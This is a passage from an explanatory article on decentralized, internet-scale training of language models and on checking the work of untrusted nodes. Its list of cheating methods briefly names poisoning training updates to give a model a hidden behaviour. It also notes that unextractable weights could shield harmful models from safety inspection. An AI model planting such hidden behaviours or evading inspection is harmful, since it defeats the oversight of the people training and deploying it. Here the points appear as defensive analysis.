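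Sarfi and colleagues also compared SparseLoCo with DeMo ("decoupled momentum"), an algorithm from Nous Research. Like SparseLoCo, DeMo sends the most important parts of an update and saves the rest, but its nodes exchange updates after every step. The comparison used eight nodes and 10 billion tokens, and DiLoCo and SparseLoCo took 15 local steps between exchanges. The last column multiplies the size of an update by the number of exchanges.

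| Method | Loss | Size of one update | Exchanges | Total per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 2.69 | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,494 GB |
| DiLoCo | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
| DeMo, better of two settings | 2.83 | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB |
| SparseLoCo, sending 3.12% of values | 2.70 | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |
| SparseLoCo, sending 0.78% of values | 2.79 | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB |

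SparseLoCo nearly matched ordinary training when nodes sent only 3.12% of the values, and it transmitted about 900 times less data. However, the model was small, and Sarfi works at Covenant AI, which uses SparseLoCo. The totals also make SparseLoCo look a little better than it is compared with DiLoCo. DiLoCo's nodes can add up their updates as they pass them around a ring, so each node's traffic hardly grows with the size of the group. A SparseLoCo node has to download every other node's update separately.

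Rounding updates to 2 bits doesn't work with every method. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that 4-bit updates raised the loss of a model with 2 billion weights by 0.09%, while 2-bit updates raised it by 32%. SparseLoCo probably tolerates 2-bit rounding because it saves its rounding errors and sends them later, whereas the team describes no such correction.

### INTELLECT-1 and Consilience

INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's model with 10 billion weights, was an early large test of DiLoCo over the internet. Jaghouar and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, using up to 14 nodes at a time in five countries. Each node had eight H100s, for a maximum of 112 GPUs at once. The nodes trained alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, before sending each other pseudo-gradients in 8 bits instead of 32. Together, these two measures cut traffic by a factor of 400.

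Jaghouar and colleagues report that each exchange took between 1 and 7 minutes, which is plausible for connections of 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second. The update is 10 GB at one byte per weight, and each node in a ring of 14 has to send about 1.9 times that amount, which takes about 5 minutes at 500 megabits per second. The GPUs spent 96% of their time computing when all the nodes were in the United States and 83% when they were on several continents. Lidin and colleagues report slightly worse averages for the run at its largest, with 8.3 minutes per exchange and 82% of the time spent computing.

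The ring was only as fast as its slowest connection, and connections sometimes slowed down for no apparent reason. The software kept measuring the speed between nodes and looked for the ring order that made the slowest link as fast as possible. A new node needed 30 to 60 minutes to download the current model, and the researchers paused all the other nodes while it did. They had tried letting the others continue, which worked but caused small jumps in the new node's loss. Since new nodes joined only every few days, they chose pausing as the safer option.

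Epoch AI calculates that Streaming DiLoCo could have avoided most of the waiting and made it possible to train a model about twice as large over the same connections. It also estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model from the same period trained with a similar amount of computing.

Nous Research used DeMo to train Consilience 40B on its Psyche network. The model has 40 billion weights and was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens of web text and computer code, which took nearly five times as much computing as INTELLECT-1. But Lidin and colleagues found that it did worse than INTELLECT-1 on all seven benchmarks they tried. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice exam questions, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

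DeMo may not have caused this. The two projects used different data, and Lidin and colleagues tested a model from Consilience's first run while the project was still underway. They were also testing a competitor's model. But Consilience shows that completing a decentralized training run with a large model doesn't guarantee that the model will be good.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B was the largest model that separate participants had trained together over the internet when Lidin and colleagues published their report on it in March 2026. They trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens using SparseLoCo, with 30 local steps per round. A scoring system called Gauntlet filtered the submitted updates, and at most 20 nodes could contribute to each round. On average, 24.4 nodes submitted updates per round and 16.9 contributed. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, so most were absent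 at any given time.

This turnover affected the training itself. Fewer nodes took part than Lidin and colleagues had planned for, so they needed more steps to reach the intended amount of data. The learning rate, which controls the size of each step, normally falls on a schedule fixed in advance. The researchers stretched this schedule by holding the rate constant for 13,500 steps. When the loss later stopped improving, they lowered the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, which helped.

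Lidin and colleagues report that they compressed the updates more than 146-fold. This follows directly from their settings. From each block of 4,096 values, a node sent the 64 largest. Each took 14 bits: 2 for the rounded value and 12 for its position, because 12 bits can distinguish 4,096 positions. Sending every value at full precision would take 32 bits each, so the ratio is:

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) = 131,072 / 896 ≈ 146

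Each node shared a compressed update only once every 30 steps, so it produced about 4,400 times less data than if it had sent full-precision gradients after every step. With 72.7 billion weights, one compressed update is about 2 GB, compared with 291 GB uncompressed.

The reported speed is harder to explain. Lidin and colleagues tested 20 nodes with at most 110 megabits per second of upload and 500 of download. In each round, the nodes trained for 20 minutes and then communicated for an average of 70 seconds, so they were computing about 94.5% of the time. But uploading 2 GB at 110 megabits per second takes about 145 seconds, twice the reported time for the whole exchange. Downloading updates from the 19 other nodes, about 38 GB, would take another 10 minutes at 500 megabits per second. If the GPUs waited for these transfers, they would be computing only about 62% of the time.

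The limits may have applied to each of a node's eight GPUs, which would bring the total close to 70 seconds, or some of the transfers may have overlapped with training. But Lidin and colleagues state the limits per node and don't describe any overlap. Until someone explains the difference, the 70-second figure isn't a good guide to how the method would perform on a single 500-megabit connection.

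The finished model's quality is easier to check because its weights are public. Lidin and colleagues compared it with the earlier decentralized models and with two models trained in data centres, Llama 2 70B from Meta and K2 from the open research project LLM360. The scores are percentages of correct answers. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text, and in WinoGrande it identifies which person or thing a word refers to.

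| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
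| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B was far better than the earlier decentralized models and roughly level with K2 and Llama 2 70B, although it was trained on less data than either. But Llama 2 came out in 2023 and K2 in 2024, and by March 2026 much smaller open-weight models could beat both. Training over the internet could therefore produce a model about as good as one trained in a data centre two or three years earlier.

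The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, since the models were trained on different data. Covenant-72B scored 62.5 on MMLU, below both K2 and Llama 2 70B, until a short final phase of training on better data, including instructions, mathematics and code, raised its score to 67.1. Training the same model on the same data in a data centre would be a cleaner test, but very expensive at this size.

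Covenant AI then fine-tuned the model for conversation outside the decentralized network. The chat version scored 26.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 19.1% for K2's chat version and 10.7% for Llama 2's. On GSM8K, which has easier word problems, it scored 63.9%, behind K2's 79.0% but ahead of Llama 2's 52.2%.

### Training on when nodes fail

In basic DiLoCo, every node waits for the slowest one before starting the next round. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes this wait. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains continuously and sends fragments of its weights to a central program, the synchronizer. The synchronizer can update a fragment after receiving it from a minimum number of learners, which can be as low as one. If it has time to spare, it waits briefly for more. It then averages what it has received, giving more weight to learners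 that have processed more data, and sends the new fragment back. A learner that has been offline for a long time copies the current model from another learner while the rest keep training.

The Decoupled DiLoCo Team tested the brief extra wait by training a model with 2 billion weights on eight learners, using two generations of chips that ran at different speeds. When the synchronizer waited for all eight learners, the chips did useful work 84% of the time and the average text score was 54.4. When it went ahead with any single learner, the chips never had to wait, but the score fell to 51.4. With the brief extra wait, the chips stayed fully busy and the score was 55.3.

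The team also simulated hardware failures while training a model with 5 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens. They assumed 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, which meant more than one failure a minute. With eight learners, 88% of the available chip time was spent on useful training, compared with 58% for ordinary data parallelism that could drop failed chips and continue. The finished models were about equally good. In tests without failures, eight learners also matched ordinary training for models with up to 9 billion weights. Sixteen learners did slightly worse in tests on a small model, which fits the earlier evidence that extra copies make results worse.

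Decoupled DiLoCo could also make good use of computers that are available only some of the time. In one experiment, the team started with four learners and added 12 more for part of the run, while keeping total computing fixed. Training took 62% as long as with four learners throughout, compared with a best possible result of 50%. Ordinary data parallelism took 80% as long, because it had to pause to send the current model to new learners and because combining gradients between distant sites slowed its steps.

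Douillard reports that Decoupled DiLoCo was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods at training Google's 12-billion-weight model across the United States, but the technical paper calls this a "somewhat contrived comparison". The team hadn't reserved extra bandwidth between the sites, as a company would for a serious run with ordinary data parallelism. A more useful result is that the eight distant learners trained about as fast as eight in the same data centre.

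These results apply only partly to networks of strangers. Google owned all the hardware, so it could trust every learner, and the connections between its sites were far faster than home internet connections. The synchronizer is also a single program that every learner depends on, although Google runs it on reliable hardware.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* doesn't require the nodes' copies of the model to match exactly. The nodes mix their weights with one another until the copies are close enough, and they do part of this mixing while they continue training. A lost message or a slow node makes the copies match a little less closely but doesn't stop training. On slow connections, the GPUs spent much more of their time computing than with DiLoCo, and the models learned about as well or nearly as well for the same amount of training. The largest model had about a billion weights, so nobody knows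 yet whether copies that match only approximately would be good enough for a model the size of Covenant-72B.

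## Training in which each participant does one part of the work

DiLoCo and similar methods require every node to hold a full copy of the model, so someone with a single gaming GPU can help train a large model only by doing a smaller job. The GPU can hold a few of the model's layers, as in Petals, or generate data that a central machine uses to update the model.

### Training with layers on different machines

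Pipeline-parallel nodes have to communicate for every piece of text, while DiLoCo's can train alone for half an hour. But Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *SWARM Parallelism* that splitting up the layers over slow connections gets easier as models get larger, which they call the square-cube law. In their simplified model, each stage of the chain multiplies two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ operations, and sends on a result with n² numbers. If n doubles, the computing takes eight times as long and the sending only four times as long.

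Language models follow a similar rule. In a model of width d, each token's activations consist of d numbers, while a typical layer has about 12d² weights. Doubling the width therefore doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation. Data parallelism lacks this advantage because its traffic grows with the number of weights.

SWARM copes with slow and unreliable nodes by assigning several nodes to each stage and building a new chain for every small batch of text. A program called a trainer keeps a running total of each node's processing time and picks the node with the lowest total, so a node that is twice as fast gets twice as many batches. If a node doesn't respond, the trainer bans it temporarily and sends the batch to another node with the same layers. Nodes also move to stages that fall behind.

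Ryabinin and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion weights this way, on cheap cloud GPUs with connections below 200 megabits per second. Several layers shared the same weights, so the model did as much computing as one with about 13 billion weights but had far fewer gradients to average.

Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralized training, has built on SWARM. Long (2024) made the company's early case for this approach in *Decentralized Training Looms*. He argued that developers could already train trillion-weight models over the internet by making them very deep, because a single layer of Llama 3 70B is only about 2 gigabytes and fits on a gaming graphics card.

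### Sending 51 numbers instead of 5,120

The square-cube law isn't enough at the size of Pluralis-8B, the company's latest model. The model is 5,120 numbers wide and trains on texts of 4,096 tokens. At four bytes per number, the activations for one text total 671 megabits and take 3.4 seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. A typical contributor's GPU needed about 0.28 seconds to compute its layers, so it would have spent most of its time waiting. Rounding the activations heavily would shorten the transfer, but the rounding errors would accumulate from stage to stage.

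Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, instead restrict what the layers can produce. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, and the last step in computing that output is to multiply by a projection matrix. Ramasinghe and colleagues constrain these matrices so that everything the layers add is a combination of the same k directions. A sender can then describe a token's activations with k numbers instead of d:

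c = (x − p − t)U

x = cUᵀ + p + t

Here x is the token's activations, and U is a d × k matrix of the shared directions. The vectors p and t are fixed values for the token's position and identity, and both nodes can look them up in their own tables. The sender computes c, and the receiver uses the second line to recover x.

Suppose the activations have three numbers and the only allowed direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the layers have so far added (3, 4, 0), the sender transmits the number 5. The receiver multiplies the direction by 5 to recover (3, 4, 0), then adds p and t. The receiver can send gradients back in the same compressed form.

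In Pluralis-8B, k is about 51, so the activations shrink 100-fold to 6.7 megabits and take about 0.03 seconds to send.

Ramasinghe and colleagues call the compression lossless, which is true of the transmission, but it gives the model's layers less freedom in what they can add. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion trainable weights, while the same design without the restriction would have about 12 billion. But ordinary models seem to make little use of much of that freedom. When they trained an unrestricted model with 2 billion weights, Ramasinghe and colleagues saw its projection matrices come to depend on fewer and fewer directions. They found that restricted models learned almost as fast as ordinary ones, especially when the shared directions could shift slowly during training. They also trained a model with 8 billion weights across four regions and report that it learned as well as with data-centre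 connections.

### One text's path through Agora

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the system that Pluralis used to train Pluralis-8B. They divided the model's 32 layers into seven stages. A worker is a node with a GPU that holds one stage, and each stage has several workers. The trainers, as in SWARM, hold no weights and don't need a GPU. Training works like this:

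1. A trainer takes a text from its share of the dataset and sends it to a worker in the first stage, favouring workers that are fast and not too busy.
2. The worker computes its layers, returns the compressed activations and frees the memory it used.
3. The trainer saves the activations and sends them to a worker in the next stage. This continues until the last stage computes the loss.
4. The trainer then goes through the stages in reverse. It sends each worker the input it had before, along with the gradient from the following stage.
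5. The worker computes its layers again to recover the intermediate results. It then computes the gradients for its own weights, which it keeps, and the gradient for its input, which it returns.
6. When the workers in a stage have processed 2,048 texts between them, or about 8.4 million tokens, each worker updates its weights using the gradients it has kept.

Recomputing the forward pass in step 5 saves memory but adds about a third to the total arithmetic, because a backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass.

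Each text makes about 14 round trips between its trainer and the workers. Unlike the tokens of an answer in Petals, training texts don't depend on each other, so the workers can process other texts while one is in transit. Pluralis-8B ran 745 trainers at once, each with one text in progress.

Workers with the same layers update their weights separately, so the weights gradually diverge. Pluralis's previous system, Node0, tried to prevent this by exchanging compressed gradients after every step. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that Node0 trained a model with 7.5 billion weights on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs, but the exchanges often failed. Some nodes averaged with only 10% of their peers.

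Agora averages weights instead of gradients. Weights change slowly, so an average that arrives a few steps late is still useful, whereas a gradient is out of date after one step. Every 20 steps, the workers in a stage average a different 5% of their weights, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps. In each exchange, a contributor sends about 1,450 megabits, which takes 7 seconds at 200 megabits per second, and exchanges are about 16 minutes apart. Sending all of the stage's weights after every step would take nearly two and a half minutes each time, while a step lasted only about 50 seconds.

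Workers continue training during an exchange, so replacing their weights with the average would erase whatever they had learned in the meantime. They add a correction instead:

new weight = current weight + (average − weight when the exchange began)

Suppose a weight is 1.00 when the exchange begins and 0.98 when the average, 0.96, arrives. The new weight is 0.98 + (0.96 − 1.00) = 0.94, which keeps the worker's own change of −0.02.

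The drift is also why the trainer returns to the same worker in step 4. Another worker's weights would be slightly different, so its gradients wouldn't match the activations from the forward pass. Avraham and colleagues tested this on a model with about 1 billion weights. After 8,000 steps, the loss was about 0.4 higher when the trainer chose the worker for the backward pass at random, which is a large difference.

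A new worker downloads a saved copy of its stage, but the copy is usually out of date by the time the worker can start. Including these old weights in the average would undo some of the other workers' progress. For the first 400 steps, the new worker therefore only receives averages, until it has received a fresh value for every weight. For the next 100 steps it also processes texts, which gives its AdamW optimizer time to replace old information about past gradients, but its weights still don't count towards the average.

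At 50 seconds per step, catching up takes about 7 hours. The number of joins in the Pluralis-8B run implies that contributors stayed about three days at a time on average, so catching up may have taken roughly a tenth of their total time.

### The Pluralis-8B run

Pluralis trained the model on 500 billion tokens of educational web text between 14 May and 23 June 2026. In total, 330 contributor nodes took part, with about 60 connected at any time. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 joins and 607 departures. Pluralis also ran its own nodes and performed several central roles, including admitting newcomers and computing the averages. The run took about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, half as much as INTELLECT-1.

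Contributors needed a GPU with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of RAM, a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second and a delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Just over half of the nodes had a top gaming card (an RTX 4090 or 5090), 22% had a data-centre card (an L40S), and the rest had workstation cards. The median node had 504 gigabytes of RAM, so many of these machines were probably servers or workstations, not home PCs. A typical gaming PC wouldn't have qualified, but the hardware was still much more modest than the eight B200s per participant in the Covenant-72B run.

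The table shows how the stages performed during the run's fastest period, with times given as medians for one batch. Contributors could join only the five middle stages.

| Stage | Layers | Waiting for data | Computing | GPU in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 19 ms | 293 ms | 87% |
| Middle (each of five) | 4 | 128–150 ms | 255–306 ms | 42–50% |
| Last | 6 | 23 ms | 501 ms | 81% |

The middle stages' GPUs were idle about half the time. Every text had to pass through all seven stages, so the slowest stage limited the speed of the others. That was the last stage, which also had to compute a probability for each of 128,256 possible tokens. The idle time was also partly deliberate, because Pluralis gave the middle stages spare capacity so that participants leaving wouldn't delay the other stages.

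The run processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its GPUs could theoretically have performed. That is 63% of what a centralized system achieved when training Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, on H100s. The comparison is rough because the models and GPUs differed, but 63% is impressive for a network whose members kept leaving.

More bandwidth didn't help once a node met the 200-megabit minimum. Delay seemed to matter more, since nodes with the longest delays processed about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest. Part of that gap was due to hardware, because half of the nodes with the shortest delays had an L40S GPU and none of those with the longest did.

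The model's quality is harder to judge because Avraham and colleagues evaluate it by its training loss, which ended at 2.41, rather than by benchmark scores. They trained a reference model on the same data in one cluster, with reliable connections and identical GPUs. Its loss was slightly lower, but they stopped it after 27,000 steps, while Pluralis-8B trained for 60,000. Both models used compressed activations and sparse averaging, so the comparison measures the harm from unreliable nodes but not any harm from those methods.

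Pluralis-8B also stopped well short of its schedule. The learning rate was set to fall over 154,900 steps, enough to cover the whole 1.3-trillion-token dataset. At 60,000 steps, the rate was still above 60% of its peak. Models usually improve noticeably as the learning rate approaches zero, so the final loss probably understates how well the method could have done.

### Unequal hardware and missed averages

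Around step 40,000, a large group of contributors left at the same time. The loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening. To test how much disruption the system could tolerate, Avraham and colleagues ran separate experiments on the model with about 1 billion weights, using four stages with up to 16 workers each.

In one experiment, workers had such different connections that the fastest processed about ten times as many texts as the slowest. There were also about 87 arrivals and 87 departures of workers during the run. The loss mostly stayed close to that of a run with equal workers and no turnover. It fell more slowly for a while when 36 workers with long delays were added, but then it recovered. Seven of those 36 failed so often that they shut themselves down.

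In another experiment, all workers were equally fast, but some failed to take part in averaging. Learning slowed sharply while fewer than about 85% of the expected workers were completing each round, and picked up again after the faulty workers were gone. This is a single test on a small model, so the threshold is only a rough guide. For the full run, Pluralis therefore made each worker shut itself down if it failed two of its last three rounds. This seems to have worked, since the machines computing the averages in a typical middle stage received 99–100% of the expected data on average.

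These results don't show that Agora could use thousands of nodes at once. More workers per stage means more copies that can drift apart, much as in DiLoCo. Avraham and colleagues left the last stage at 16 workers, even though it was slowing the whole run, because they expected more copies to do more harm than good. The copies were already drifting apart slightly faster than their average was moving, which suggests that they should have been averaged more often.

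Long proposed a deeper model with more stages, which would avoid adding copies, but each extra stage adds two round trips for each text. Lookups in the shared directory of nodes also took 9 to 10 times as long as before when contributors joined, though they later sped up again.

### Keeping contributors from copying the model

If anyone can download a model, it is hard to charge for using it. Pluralis wants contributors to share the income from a model they trained together, so none of them should be able to obtain all the weights. Giving each participant only some of the layers helps, but someone could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every layer.

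Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, try to prevent this by regularly scrambling the weights in a way that cancels out. Suppose one stage ends by multiplying by a matrix V and the next begins by multiplying by a matrix U. The two nodes choose a random matrix T and use this identity:

VU = (VT)(T⁻¹U)

The first node replaces V with VT, the second replaces U with T⁻¹U, and both delete T. The model's output is unchanged, but weights taken from the two nodes at different times no longer work together. For example, if V, U and T are the single numbers 2, 3 and 5, the new V is 10 and the new U is 0.6. Their product is still 6, but the old V multiplied by the new U gives 1.2.

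In a standard language model, the scrambling ties each stage to its neighbours on both sides. An attacker therefore needs a copy of every stage from within three consecutive scramblings. Long and colleagues calculate the chance of this as

(1 − (1 − p)^(3R))^S

where p is the share of nodes that the attacker controls, R is the number of copies of each stage and S is the number of stages. With 1% of the nodes, 10 copies and 20 stages, the chance is about 2 in a trillion. Over 100,000 scramblings, that adds up to about 1 in 5 million. With 10% of the nodes, however, the chance is 42% every time.

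The formula assumes that the network assigns nodes to stages at random each time. Long and colleagues suggest making the attack harder by keeping nodes in the same stage and making newcomers wait. The protection still depends on no attacker controlling a large share of the nodes, which is hard to ensure if one person can join under many names.

Long and colleagues also tested what an attacker could do with a complete set of stolen stages from different times. They scrambled the layers of Llama 3.2 1B separately and put them together, which produced a model with a perplexity above 60,000, no better than random weights. They then trained this model to repair the mismatches. Reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% as much computing as training a new model to the same level, and reaching 17 took about 80%.

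That result covers only one kind of attack. If an attacker could make the same activations pass between two stages at different times, they could calculate the missing matrix directly. Long and colleagues argue that the network would detect such fake activations, but they don't test this defence.

Scrambling once every 30 seconds added just 1.6% to training time and about 3% to the delay when running a model. But all the experiments simulated the network on a single machine, and the training tests used only small GPT-2 models. The method also doesn't work with AdamW, the optimizer used for Pluralis-8B. AdamW stores averages of squared gradients, and squaring removes the plus and minus signs that a node would need to scramble them correctly.

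The Pluralis-8B run is therefore not evidence that the scrambling works. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the full weights, but this is true only of the contributors, because Pluralis itself ran workers in all seven stages and saved copies of their weights.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that unextractable weights could also be dangerous. Outsiders couldn't disable such a model's weights or examine them for safety problems, and people could use the method to host harmful services without fear of a takedown. They propose that a diverse group of participants monitor the model together, which would work only if enough of them wanted to.

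### Scattered nodes that generate attempts

Reinforcement learning can use scattered machines without splitting the model's layers among them. It improves an already trained model, often using mathematics or programming problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. The correct attempts are 0.75 above average, so training makes them more likely, and the wrong ones are 0.25 below average, so training makes them less likely. If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

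Generating attempts suits distant nodes because they only have to send back text. At four bytes per token, a 10,000-token attempt is about 40 kilobytes, while one compressed update in the Covenant-72B run was 2 gigabytes. As in SETI@home, the nodes don't have to exchange anything with each other, so if one drops out, the project loses only that node's unfinished work.

The central trainer has to send out new weights after each update. A model with 32 billion weights at two bytes each is 64 gigabytes, which takes 17 minutes to download at 500 megabits per second. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the nodes keep generating attempts with an older version of the model during the download. Epoch AI reports that this version is often two to five updates behind. The trainer then has to run each attempt through the current model before learning from it, which takes extra computation.

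Most of the work can happen on the scattered nodes, because generating text takes more GPU time than computing the gradients. GPUs generate text inefficiently, since they must reread the model's weights from memory for each new token.

Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI described in December 2025 as the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run so far. The company started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. Trusted central machines updated the weights, while more than 800 nodes generated attempts at problems with a model up to two updates old. Prime Intellect checked the nodes' work with a method called TOPLOC, so it didn't have to trust them. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) names only 18 contributors of computing power in its acknowledgements, so a few of them probably supplied many of the nodes.

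INTELLECT-2 also discarded every group in which all the attempts had the same score, since the model couldn't learn anything from them. The nodes had to generate more attempts to make up for this, and in total they used four times as much computing as the central trainer. About 80% of the computing could therefore be done on distant machines.

This division of labour normally requires each generating node to hold the whole model, and 64 gigabytes of weights won't fit on a gaming card without heavy compression. Prime Intellect got around this in another project, SYNTHETIC-2, by splitting a model's layers across several nodes to generate training data. The approach also needs a good model to start from. INTELLECT-2 is evidence that a scattered network can help refine a model with 32 billion weights, but it doesn't show that such a network could have produced QwQ-32B, the starting model.

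Prime Intellect trained its next and much larger model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting. *INTELLECT-3* (Prime Intellect Team, 2025) describes a model with 106 billion weights that uses 12 billion of them for each token. The company started from another open-weight model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, and ran asynchronous reinforcement learning on up to 512 H200s, data-centre GPUs with more memory than the H100.

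INTELLECT-3's size may help explain the choice. At two bytes per weight, each new version is 212 gigabytes and would take almost an hour to download at 500 megabits per second. A node would need at least nine 24-gigabyte gaming cards just to hold it. The model also learned to use tools over many turns, so generating an attempt involves running other software as well as the model.

INTELLECT-3 shows that asynchronous training works for a model of its size, and Epoch AI sees its success as a step toward larger decentralized runs. But Prime Intellect chose a central cluster for this larger model even though it had already built a decentralized network for the same kind of training, which suggests that the network wasn't yet the more practical option.

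## Checking the work of strangers

Prime Intellect could use text from INTELLECT-2's scattered nodes because it checked their work. Volunteers have little reason to cheat, but people paid for each job can earn more by doing less work than they claim. Bitcoin deals with a similar problem by using puzzles that take enormous amounts of computation to solve but almost none to check. But Lin and Zhang (2026) point out in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* that checking a language model's answer takes about as much computation as computing it again.

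### Ways to cheat

A dishonest participant can:

- claim to have hardware that it lacks;
- pose as many participants, a trick called a Sybil attack;
- run a smaller or more heavily compressed model than the customer asked for, skip layers, ignore part of a long prompt, or return an old answer to a similar question;
- copy someone else's training update, or submit one update under several names;
- poison training with an update that damages the model or gives it a hidden behaviour.

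io.net, a GPU marketplace that uses the Solana blockchain, had trouble with both fake hardware and fake identities in April 2024. It was about to hand out a new token, and suppliers expected a share. Around 18 April, about 1.8 million fake GPUs tried to connect, according to a post-mortem by its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, quoted in The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop* adds that people were selling virtual GPUs for the purpose, and that attackers used leaked user IDs to make fake nodes appear on io.net's public list. The network had recently reported over half a million nodes. When io.net tested them, it at first identified 120,000 as verified.

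On 25 April someone also altered io.net's records describing the GPUs, according to an article on Binance, though io.net's security chief said the GPUs themselves were safe. ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024) reported that the number of active GPUs fell from 600,000 to 10,000 after a security update. Some of the missing GPUs were real, but their owners hadn't yet restarted and updated their software, so the drop doesn't show how many were fake.

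A network can catch crude fakes by giving each new node a test job with a known answer, as Lin and Zhang propose. But passing only shows that a node can do the work, and the node may still skip some of it on later jobs.

### Why honest GPUs disagree

The obvious way to check a job is to repeat it and compare the results, but two GPUs can run the same job correctly and still give slightly different results. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum matters. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01.

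A GPU divides long sums among many parallel units. The order of addition depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests processed together), and it can slightly change the result. If two candidates for the next token are nearly tied, that small difference can change which one is chosen, and then the rest of the answer changes too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen model with 235 billion weights received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most likely token.

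The differences are less random than they look. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that results matched to the last bit when the GPU type, software, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs were all the same. The only exceptions came from certain routines for compressed weights, in which parallel units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact results of several GPU types. To reproduce a node's results, a checker would need to know its set-up and the batch size at each step. Rounding errors could also help expose a false claim about hardware, because they differ between GPU types.

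A network can also make every GPU add in the same order, but this slows the GPUs down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead at about 34% in SGLang, a widely used inference program, and this kind of fix gives identical results only between GPUs of the same type. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, whose matrix multiplications gave identical results across three generations of Nvidia data-centre GPUs. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a simpler solution for a network that can choose its hardware, which is to run every job on a fixed type of GPU, publish the encrypted result and allow time for a challenge.

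### Running the model again

A checker already has the text of the answer, so it can run all the tokens through the model in one pass instead of generating them again one at a time. Karvonen and colleagues say this is often 3 to 5 times as fast as generating, and *INTELLECT-2* reports checks up to 100 times as fast.

If exact equality is too much to ask, the checker can measure how far a result is from what it expected. Karvonen and colleagues do this with Token-DiFR, which makes use of the way models choose tokens. The software adds a random number to each candidate's score and picks the highest total. If the node and the checker start from the same random seed, they get the same random numbers and should nearly always pick the same token. In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched. For the rest, the checker computes:

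gap = highest total − total of the token the node chose

Suppose the checker's two best candidates have totals of 5.31 and 5.30. A node that chose the second has a gap of 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. A gap of 2 would be suspicious, and many large gaps suggest a different model. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original. It adds no work for the node. The method is less sensitive when the network allows several types of GPU, because honest results then vary more. In one such test, it had trouble detecting a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the choices are.

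INTELLECT-2 instead used activation fingerprints from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). The node records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer in a compact code. This takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 81 kilobytes for a 10,000-token answer. The checker runs the model on the same text and compares the activations, allowing small differences. INTELLECT-2 rewarded nodes for valid batches and penalized them for invalid ones. Checkers could check only a random sample of batches because no node knew which ones they would pick. Prime Intellect later adapted TOPLOC to models split across several nodes for SYNTHETIC-2, which anyone could join.

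Fingerprints have two weaknesses, according to Karvonen and colleagues. The first is that TOPLOC's tolerance for honest differences is wide enough to miss some compressed models. Their own version, Activation-DiFR, could detect 4-bit compression from just two tokens. The second weakness affects fingerprints in general. They can confirm that the model would produce certain activations when given the text, but not that the model wrote the text. A node could write an answer with a small model, run the large model over it once, and submit a perfect fingerprint. This would save money because reading text takes less compute than generating it.

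In *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025), the node instead submits the model's probabilities for likely tokens, and the checker recomputes them at ten positions. Singh says this resists the small-model trick. Karvonen and colleagues class LOGIC among the methods that can't confirm how a text was generated. It might still catch a small model if the large model gives its word choices low probability, but a shared random seed is a more direct test. INTELLECT-2 added separate checks on how nodes chose tokens.

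All of these methods require the checker to have the weights and the prompt, so in a network of strangers, at least one more party reads the user's text.
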